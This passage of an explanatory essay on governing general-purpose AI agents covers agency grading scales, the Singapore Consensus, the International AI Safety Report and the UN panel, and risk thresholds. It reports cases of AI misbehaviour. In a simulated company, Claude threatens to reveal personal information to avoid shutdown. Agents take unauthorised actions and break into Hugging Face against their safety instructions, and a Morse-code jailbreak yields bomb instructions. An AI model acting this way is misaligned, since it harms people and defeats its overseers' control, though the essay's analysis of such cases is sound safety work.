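| Least clear | How firm the restriction has to be | Whether a customer who ignores an exclusion becomes the provider | Who must prevent failures that arise between the models |

### Degrees of agency

In all three cases the Act asks yes-or-no questions about generality and intended use. None of them concerns how much the agent does without supervision, which is what most people find worrying about agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose grading each agent from 0 to 5 on four properties:

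- **Autonomy** is how far the agent acts without outside direction. At level 1 it does a single task by itself, at level 3 it does most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.
- **Efficacy** is how much the agent can change its environment, and how much that environment matters.
- **Goal complexity** runs from one simple aim to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order.
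- **Generality** runs from a single task, such as one game, to everything that people can do with their minds.

The autonomy scale is adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The efficacy scale combines how much influence an agent has with whether its environment is physical or simulated. An agent with minor influence in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with almost complete control of a simulation, because a simulation, unlike the physical world, can usually be reset.

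Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems as examples. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, and Waymo is a self-driving taxi.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The grades are the researchers' judgements, not test results, and the two language models are now very old. But the table shows that generality and agency are different things. Waymo is the most autonomous of the four and less general than either language model. Claude with tools has the same generality as ChatGPT-3.5 and scores higher in every other column. A test for GPAI measures only generality, the last column.

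Grades suit agents because users can often adjust an agent's autonomy. A yes-or-no test can give a different answer every time a user changes a setting, while a graded scale would record the change as a move from, say, level 2 to level 4. Regulators can also match safeguards to the grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. With a single category of "agent", a regulator would have to apply either the stricter or the looser rules to both.

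The proposed scales have gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulations, the physical world, and "mediated" settings in which the agent influences the world only through people. An agent that pays a refund or deletes a database fits none of these well, since it acts directly but touches nothing physical. This omission is important because online agents are now so common.

A single autonomy grade also works better for a car, which has one job, than for a general agent, whose autonomy can vary with the type of action. An office agent, for example, may draft emails freely, send them only after approval and have no access to payments. Grading each permission separately would be more informative, but it would also be more work.

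There is no agreed way to measure most of these properties either, and a company that grades its own product has a reason to give it a low score. Goal complexity is a partial exception, because researchers can estimate it from how long people need for the tasks that an agent completes reliably. A law would still need fixed thresholds, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment above a certain amount, and degrees are useful for deciding where to set them.

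### How much the setup changes the result

An agent's grades can change while its model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" depending on its environment and tools. Web access can make an agent more effective, and memory can let it pursue goals for longer.

A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to document the system configuration because scaffolding, tools and memory may substantially affect the outcome.

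Agents' performance also varies in real use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office in 2025. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for them and lost money overall. Some months later, with newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better. Anthropic then put the same system in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

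The improvement in Anthropic's office is weak evidence about scaffolding, because the models had also changed. The failure at the newspaper is more interesting, because the system was the same and the main difference was the people around it. This was only one trial, and journalists may have tried harder than most customers to trick the agent. But a company that had tested the system only in its own office would have been much too optimistic about it.

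This makes it difficult to certify an agent permanently. A new tool, a longer memory or a different group of users can each make an old test result misleading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when such changes turn one agent into another, and they see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people deploy them. The EU's rule for modified models depends on the compute used in the modification, so none of these changes would trigger it.

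### The case for one class

The best reason to keep agents within the GPAI framework is that their most dangerous abilities mostly come from the model, so it makes sense for its developer to test for them once. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that some safeguards, such as preventing the model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably in the model than in each downstream agent.

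Excluding agents would also create an easy way around the law. Almost any chatbot becomes an agent once a developer gives it a browser and lets it take several steps. If that change took the product out of the class, the developer would have fewer duties for the more capable version than for the less capable one.

The EU rules already let regulators consider agency when they assess a model. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether it designates the model as one with systemic risk. The Code of Practice asks providers of such models to evaluate them with tools and scaffolding where relevant. Providers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Agents are relevant to all four, particularly loss of control.

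This has limits, because the developer of a model cannot test every combination of tools that customers will later use. A developer that can find out whether its model is able to hack into a server still can't find out whether a particular shop will give its refund agent a server password.

### The case for separate rules

The most obvious difference between agents and chatbots is that an agent's mistakes take effect immediately. If a chatbot recommends deleting the wrong folder, the user has a chance to notice, whereas an agent may have deleted it already. In 2026, developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

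An agent's permissions matter as much as its abilities. In a simulated company, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to internal emails. Claude read that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Removing its permission either to read private emails or to send messages would have prevented the threat without any change to the model. The situation was artificial, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in a real office.

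Interaction between agents is a third reason, and probably the one that existing rules handle worst. Tests of single models reveal little about what happens when many agents work together, pass on each other's errors or compete. The vending business is a mild example, in which a second agent helped. In other arrangements, an agent could follow another's mistake as an instruction.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided neatly between companies. These assumptions are harder to maintain for agents. Some of the Act's standards also fit agents poorly. For example, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. That requirement makes less sense for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance than for a program that recognises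 images, because efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict in housing decisions and there is no single correct answer to compare with.

These are strong reasons to add rules for agents, but not to remove the underlying models from the GPAI class. The model can stay in the class because of its capabilities, while the rules for the agent depend on its permissions and how closely people supervise it. The refund agent could then need stricter payment controls than a research assistant that can only read web pages, even though the assistant is far more general.

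### The Singapore companion report

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann take roughly this approach. They keep general-purpose AI as the subject throughout, and a companion report addresses managing the risks of agents. The companion report covers general-purpose agents that can perceive, plan, remember and execute, following a four-part model from an international telecommunications standard. It leaves out risks that agents inherit from their underlying AI models, unless acting as an agent makes those risks worse or substantially different.

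The companion report sets out ten principles, grouped by the stage at which they matter most. The last column below is an illustration for the refund agent and does not come from the report.

| Stage | Principle | Problem it addresses | For a refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | The agent can do more than its task requires | It can refund an order but not change prices |
| Design | Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or for whom | Every refund carries the agent's own identifier |
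| Design | Auditability | There is no record to investigate | The shop keeps a log that nobody can quietly edit |
| Testing | Validated deployment | Nobody knows how the agent fails | It starts with refunds under €20 |
| Testing | Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploit the agent or its suppliers | Testers hide false instructions in customer messages |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Errors spread and grow between agents | A faulty stock agent cannot trigger mass refunds |
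| Operation | Runtime assurance | Behaviour drifts after release | The software pauses it if refunds suddenly double |
| Operation | Interruptibility | Nobody can stop or reverse an action | Staff can halt it with a switch it cannot reach |
| Operation | Legibility | People cannot follow its reasoning | Staff can see why it approved each refund |
| Operation | Human oversight | Serious actions go ahead without review | A person approves anything above €200 |

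None of the principles requires a yes-or-no decision about whether something is an agent. A company can apply them more or less strictly depending on what its product can do, and a narrow agent may need most of them.

Least privilege has the most support. Official guidance from Singapore and China recommends it, and so do several large developers. In the traditional version, an administrator sets permissions once. The companion report goes further and recommends that an agent's permissions change with its current task, so that it loses access to the payment tool when it moves on to answering a question about delivery.

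Developers also isolate agents. In its work on Claude Code, Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both the files it can change and the networks it can reach, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted access to one to get around a limit on the other. OpenAI turns off network access for its coding agents by default and lets them edit files only in the active workspace.

Responsibility for these controls is split as in the three legal cases. The agent's developer builds the permission checks, the company using the agent decides which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud provider supplies the isolated environment. This split is harder to achieve with open-source agents. Huawei Cloud warned that OpenClaw, a very popular one, runs directly on the user's machine with the user's own permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also takes over the machine. OpenClaw's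 developers cannot make every user set up a safer environment.

The principles are not yet a substitute for law. These frameworks recommend least privilege without making it an enforceable duty, and practices for groups of agents are still at the research stage. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and bases them largely on official guidance, published research and developers' accounts of their own practices. Agreement among these sources shows that a practice is accepted, but it is much weaker evidence that the practice prevents accidents. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often each control stopped an agent from doing something harmful and how often an agent got past it.

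## How research agendas separate technical questions from policy

The main report of the Singapore Consensus covers technical AI safety research, meaning research on how to assess, build, monitor and control AI systems so that they are safe. It leaves out AI policy research, which concerns the rules, institutions and incentives that govern AI. For example, whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is a technical question, but whether the law should require the developer to find out is a policy question. The Singapore companion report on agents has a broader scope and discusses which company should do what to keep an agent safe.

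The Singapore Consensus separates science from policy by excluding policy questions. Two other bodies of work on GPAI, the *International AI Safety Report* and that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, cover policy without recommending what governments should do.

### The 2025 Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025) sets out the results of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries took part. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, academics from American and Chinese universities, and officials from the EU's AI Office and several national AI safety institutes.

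A planning committee of eight academics prepared the first draft, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen lists of research priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the conference, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and in-person discussion. They aimed to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

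Tegmark and colleagues do not describe a vote or any other formal test of agreement. Contributors took part as individuals, so listing an OpenAI employee does not commit OpenAI to anything. "Consensus" here seems to mean that all the participants had a chance to correct the text, which is weaker than each of them approving it line by line.

The scope statement limits the discussion to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes AI policy research. It does not define policy research or explain why it is excluded. The most likely reason is that the exclusion made agreement easier. Tegmark and colleagues note that companies and countries compete over AI but have a common interest in some safety work, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information about aircraft. An American laboratory and a Chinese one can agree that a test for biological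 abilities is unreliable without agreeing on whether governments should license either of them.

They call technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for AI safety, and write that the outcome will also depend on people's choices, such as whether to use these solutions and make them part of effective risk management.

### Assessment, development and control

The 2025 edition sorts technical research into three areas. It follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, in which several layers of protection make it less likely that one failure will cause harm.

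The first area, risk assessment, measures how severe and how likely a harm is. Its methods include benchmarks, audits and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Much of this work is needed because current tests miss problems. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that reliably gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Tegmark and colleagues also want better metrology, the science of measurement, so that two teams testing the same model get the same result.

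During development, engineers have to specify what the system should do, check that the specification matches what people need, build the system, and verify that it does what they specified. Each step can go wrong. For example, a developer who rewards a chatbot for answers that users like may get one that panders to each user's opinions, because the reward did not capture what the developer wanted.

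Control begins once the system exists and includes filters on a chatbot's answers, off-switches, and procedures that let a person override a decision. Harder problems include how a weaker system could supervise a stronger one and how to contain an AI that tries to escape supervision.

The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a language model to block questions about biological weapons. If the system is the model alone, the filter is a form of control. If the system is the model plus the filter, adding the filter is part of development. (A caption in the 2025 edition uses this example but assigns the second case to risk assessment, apparently by mistake.)

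All three areas include topics that also have a policy side. In these cases the agenda mostly asks whether something can be done and how well, and leaves it to others to decide whether anyone must do it:

- **Risk thresholds.** Researchers look for measurable signs that a model has become dangerous. Governments and companies decide what happens when a model crosses the line.
- **Incident reporting.** Researchers work out what an AI system should log and how developers could pool reports of serious failures. Legislators decide which companies have to report, to whom and how quickly.
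- **Hardware controls.** Researchers study whether chips could show what is running on them, or block unauthorised work. Diplomats decide whether to sign an agreement that relies on such chips.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the second edition with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. It came out in July 2026, after a two-day meeting in May. It keeps much of the first edition's structure, but several changes make the text more relevant to policymakers.

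| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Organising committee | 8 people, all from universities or research institutes | 14 people, including one from a government agency and one from an industry body |
| Policy research | Excluded | Out of scope |
| Limits of technical work | Technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" | Better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability |
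| Research areas | Assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Societal resilience | One paragraph at the end of the control chapter | A chapter with three parts |
| Note for policymakers | None | Four pages, sorted by policy domain |

The exclusion of policy research is now a separate sentence with the same meaning. The scope statement no longer includes the phrase "necessary but not sufficient", and the executive summary makes a stronger point instead. Casper and Mindermann write there that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt good practices. They also call for "robust standards and policy frameworks" to match scientific progress, but don't propose any.

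All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on. The six new members include Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led group. So the committee steering the agenda now includes people from organisations that make rules for AI developers or represent the companies that would have to follow them.

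#### Societal resilience

Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Casper and Mindermann made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that efforts to prevent harm were not enough alone. Its three parts are monitoring how AI spreads and how people use it, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

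The change is partly a reorganisation. The 2025 edition already covered much of the monitoring work, such as watermarks for AI-generated images and ways to trace a model's origin, but classified it as control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has a chapter on societal resilience, and the new Singapore chapter is explicitly linked to it.

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside the company has access to them, and increasingly use them to supervise other models. One newer research proposal is to build secure channels through which outside authorities could learn about such use once it crossed a regulatory threshold. Engineers would build the channels and legislators would set the threshold, which is the usual division of labour. Another priority in the same chapter is to study "which levers governments and companies can use to mitigate risks",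 which is policy research by most definitions.

#### The note for policymakers

The 2026 edition also has a note called "Research Priorities by Policy Area". It opens by describing the Consensus as a scientific agreement about research priorities, "not a policy document". It then sorts the research into seven domains that a government department might recognise:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
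- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, which anyone can download
- loss of control, and oversight of AI that helps to develop AI

Each entry explains what is at stake, lists the most urgent research and points to the relevant sections. The entry on biological and chemical security covers uplift studies, filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from open models, and the screening of DNA orders. The main report spreads these topics over three of its four chapters.

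The note can help a ministry decide which research to fund, but it does not specify what the ministry should prohibit or require. For instance, the biology entry lists "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" as a need, but does not say who would set them or what would happen to a company that exceeded one. Casper and Mindermann also include agreed risk thresholds and shared incident reporting among the needs common to every domain.

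Singapore's government has taken up some of the excluded questions through diplomacy. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Singapore, which hosted the conference, evidently sees a need for both research and rules but discusses them in different places.

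### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it since. The first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had 75 expert contributors. The report was restricted to general-purpose AI from the start. In his note on the interim edition, Bengio said the next would give more detail about AI's effect on the environment.

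The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) covered environmental impact. The second edition, a year later, dropped that topic, along with bias, privacy and copyright, to focus on what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI.

They say that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, and they give three reasons:

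1. There is a lot of uncertainty about risks at the frontier, so a rigorous review of the evidence is especially useful there.
2. Other bodies, including the UN panel, are assessing the broader effects of AI, and a narrower report complements their work.
3. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park emphasised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, including misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control.

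The first reason is the most convincing, because governments can already find plenty of research on biased software but much less on whether future models could escape human control. The second reason depended on work that did not yet exist when the report came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its panel that month, and the panel published nothing substantial until July. The third reason permits the narrower focus but does not require it, because the declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

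The new edition still covers some effects on society in its chapter on systemic risks, which are risks that come from widespread deployment. The chapter deals with jobs and human autonomy, so a labour ministry can read about whether AI will replace office workers, but will have to look elsewhere for evidence on whether AI treats job applicants fairly.

The series also differs from the Singapore Consensus in how it handles policy. The 2026 edition "does not make specific policy recommendations", but about a third of its main chapters concern risk management, including the practices of companies and governments. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. They treat such facts as part of the evidence, without saying whether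 more jurisdictions should do the same.

Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act before they have good evidence, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. The researchers try to reduce the uncertainty but leave governments to decide when to act.

The report probably has to avoid recommending policy because of how it is produced. Its expert advisers include nominees of China, the EU and India. They gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorses any regulatory approach. If the writers had recommended licensing frontier developers, some governments might well have withdrawn their support. The independent writing team had full control over the content, so governments could object to a passage but not delete it.

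### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as their first co-chairs.

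The panel is mandated to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI every year, not just GPAI. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". It presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met for substantive talks in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN thus has scientists assess the evidence in one institution and governments discuss how to respond in another, though the Dialogue has no power to regulate either.

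#### What the July 2026 report covers

The panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) lists seven domains in its announcement:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
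- management, governance and reliability

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls foundation models and general-purpose AI its "main topic". It also discusses task-specific AI, which the panel says has measurable benefits when the task is well defined and the data are available.

The panel covers several subjects that the *International AI Safety Report* dropped. It finds that current models "exclude and discriminate against many individuals, communities and cultures". One cause is that developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. The panel also discusses the environment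 and privacy. Copyright is not named in any of the seven domains, so it is less clear that anyone has taken over that subject.

Governance is one of the seven domains, a clear difference from the Singapore Consensus. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments by developers. It found them fragmented, mostly corporate, and seldom tested for whether they work. This is policy research in the ordinary sense. The panel tries to remain "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", although it comes close to recommending a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists, which it calls "one promising option".

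The exclusion of military uses prevents the panel from assessing autonomous weapons or the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technology. The panel can still examine whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, which it lists among the questions on which the evidence is still poor.

The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The first, in September 2026, was about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief, which combines technical findings about how agents came to violate their safety instructions with a review of practices from other high-risk fields, such as incident reporting in aviation. A planned brief will cover governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness.

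The three bodies are less independent than their different sponsors suggest. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore committee. Mindermann has advised Bengio on the report and helped to write both Singapore editions. Those editions also draw on the report. Readers should not count similar descriptions of a risk from all three bodies as three separate opinions.

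### Which questions fall inside each boundary

The table below shows whether each of five sample questions falls within each body's published scope. None of the bodies has published such a table, so the answers are interpretations. "Partly" means the body studies relevant evidence or methods but leaves the decision to others.

The agendas differ most on discrimination. The Singapore agenda includes research on inequality and on multilingual safety tests, so measuring discrimination fits its scope, but none of the seven domains in its policy note is about discrimination.

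| Question | Singapore Consensus (2026) | *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model help someone make a weapon? | In | In | In for civilian misuse; out for military uses |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Partly: how to define and measure thresholds, but not what the law should allow | Partly: describes thresholds that others use, but recommends none | Partly: can assess the evidence, but not prescribe a limit |
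| Who must report an incident? | Partly: how to build a reporting system, but not who has the duty | Partly: can describe existing duties, but not propose new ones | Partly: can compare reporting systems, but not prescribe one |
| Does a model discriminate? | In, but not a priority domain | Out | In |
| Do existing rules reduce harm? | Out | In, without recommendations | In, without prescriptions |

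## Whether the separation holds, and what it leaves out

The best argument for keeping policy out of a technical research agenda is that rivals can cooperate on methods while disagreeing about rules. Casper and Mindermann suggest that competitors could share some risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification methods while giving up little or no competitive advantage. The contributors to their 2026 agenda included staff of Alibaba and Huawei as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they would be unlikely to all endorse one proposal for licensing frontier models.

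Leaving out policy can also protect the credibility of findings. Suppose scientists report that a model can help people make a virus and, in the same document, they call for a licensing law. A government that opposes licensing has a reason to distrust the finding. If the scientists report only the finding, that government can accept it and still reject the law. The UN panel is trying a less strict version of this approach, comparing existing rules without prescribing any, but it is too new to show whether governments will trust it as much.

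A scope statement also discourages readers from treating a computer scientist's opinion on policy as a scientific finding. Someone who knows how to train a neural network may not know whether a fine would deter a large company, or how much danger the public should tolerate in exchange for better medicines. This argument is weaker than the others, because conference organisers could also solve the problem by inviting economists and lawyers.

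The separation works only if researchers can answer the technical questions without first settling the political ones. That can be difficult, as it is with risk thresholds.

### A risk threshold, step by step

Suppose a government wants to ban the release of any model that gives an untrained person too much help in growing a dangerous virus. Measuring the help sounds technical, while deciding how much is too much sounds political. Engineers have long divided safety this way. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives a standard definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Researchers can estimate the risk, but deciding what is "unacceptable" is a value judgement, and industries differ on it.

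The difficulty starts with the choice of test. Researchers could give the model a written virology exam, ask volunteers to plan an experiment with its help, or put the volunteers in a laboratory. Casper and Mindermann cite a study in which frontier models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology procedures. They also cite *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a laboratory trial in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A regulator who relied on comparisons with experts might prohibit a model that a regulator who relied on laboratory trials with novices would allow.

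Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, criticise an OpenAI study of biological threats on similar grounds. They approve of its comparison of language models with the internet as sources of information, but object that it measured only a few hours of searching, while an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment. Whoever designs such a test has to decide which of these obstacles society is relying on for its safety.

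The measured risk also depends on the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. This is sensible for a single release, but if the comparison group can use last year's best model, each new model may pass because it adds only a little, even though ten such releases together add a lot. Comparing every model with the internet of 2022 would show the accumulated risk, but it would also attribute to the newest model help that people could already get elsewhere.

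Even the statistics involve a judgement about caution. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete the work without the model and 10% can with it. By the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial with 100 people in each group would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times out of five, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group. When a small trial finds no significant difference, the model may be harmless or the trial may have been too small. Allowing the release would then put the burden of proof on the people who fear the model, while blocking it would put the burden on the company.

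The outcome also depends on how the government words the rule. The model in this example doubles the success rate by adding five percentage points, so it would break a rule against doubling the rate but comply with one that allows an increase of up to ten points.

To turn the result into a risk, someone has to estimate how many people would try and what else could stop them. Suppose that 20 people try each year, and that one in 1,000 of those who complete the laboratory work goes on to cause an epidemic that kills a million people. The model's contribution is then:

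20 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 extra deaths a year, on average

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with any precision. The average here represents one extra epidemic every thousand years or so. More measurement would not settle whether that is acceptable. Some people would accept it in return for faster medical research, while others would give up much more to avoid a single catastrophe than to avoid the same number of deaths spread over centuries.

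The Singapore agenda's call for research on thresholds for unacceptable risk is therefore hard to reconcile with its exclusion of policy research. Researchers could reduce the problem by publishing results for several tests, comparison groups and levels of caution. Officials could then see whether a model passes under one set of choices and fails under another. This would preserve a weaker separation, in which researchers identify the value judgements and leave them to officials.

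At present, developers often make these judgements themselves. According to Casper and Mindermann, several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse from their models, and others are about to release similarly capable models for anyone to download. Some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing a threshold they had set. Such a company measures the risk, decides how much is acceptable and chooses how to respond.

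### Safety depends on the context of use

Narayanan and Kapoor also object more generally that most questions about AI safety cannot be answered by looking at a model alone. A phishing email, for instance, may contain only a deadline reminder and a link. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To prevent such emails, a developer would have to stop its model writing emails at all, so the main defences have to be elsewhere, in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they limit the argument mainly to deliberate misuse and things like cheating on homework.

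*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts several of their points. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. The two sides are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that safety work on models is useless.

Their objection counts more against research that looks only at models than against the line between technical research and policy. Engineers have long studied context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Frontier AI researchers, by contrast, typically study whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of where people use it. An engineer can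 test an email scanner without recommending a law, and the Singapore agenda includes field tests of how AI affects mental health, education and jobs.

However, context also includes institutions. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and its nurses notice mistakes but fear trouble if they report them. To judge how safe the system is, one has to study the nurses' incentives, and advice to change those incentives is policy advice on a small scale. Casper and Mindermann include an organisation's processes and incentives in their section on system safety, but they do not explain why incentives inside a company are a technical subject while incentives created by law are not.

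### Which harms count as safety

A safety agenda needs a list of harms, and official lists vary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated addressing discrimination and bias as part of making systems safe and effective. California's vetoed SB 1047, also presented as a safety bill, focused on critical harm.

Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped organise at Stanford in November 2023 between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability.

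In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) develop a similar view in more detail. They propose that any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes caused by future systems and the other to the methods of engineering. The engineering definition would exclude proposals to license models by their training compute and philosophical work on why an AI might seek power. They also argue that minor and catastrophic harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

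Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, one for each definition, to show that the broad definition would also reduce harm. In the broad community, funders rank projects by how much harm each should prevent, and governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the other two communities to do worse because they put some useful projects and experts at a disadvantage from the start.

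This comparison is less convincing than it looks. Real funders don't know which projects prevent the most harm. If they did, restricting their choice could not help, almost by definition. Since they don't, a narrow field may achieve more if its members share methods and can check each other's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do respond well to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and that the field would still prioritize it wherever it was the best way to reduce harm.

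Fearnley and Habli call the scope of safety "inherently political" and describe both a benefit and a drawback of widening it. Traditional safety engineering dealt with harm to health, property and the environment. In AI, "safety" now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as lower emotional wellbeing. A wider definition encourages developers to say exactly which harms they have considered, but it can also make the word nearly meaningless. To illustrate the drawback, they cite a journalist's comparison with a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. They take no position on whether the change has been good overall.

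Another approach is to count what researchers publish. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They finished the search on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They then screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 383, about one in seven.

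The largest group of these papers was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples in training data. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and included the papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction, and that presenting it as mainly about extinction drives away people who work on other dangers.

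This is good evidence against equating AI safety with existential risk, but little evidence on whether an agenda should exclude policy. The search favoured technical papers, partly because "robust" is a common word in machine learning. The review also dropped any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and a study of licensing law could easily fail that test. It mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the newest safety research appears first. The review therefore can't show how much of the field is policy research.

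### Methods that exist but go unused

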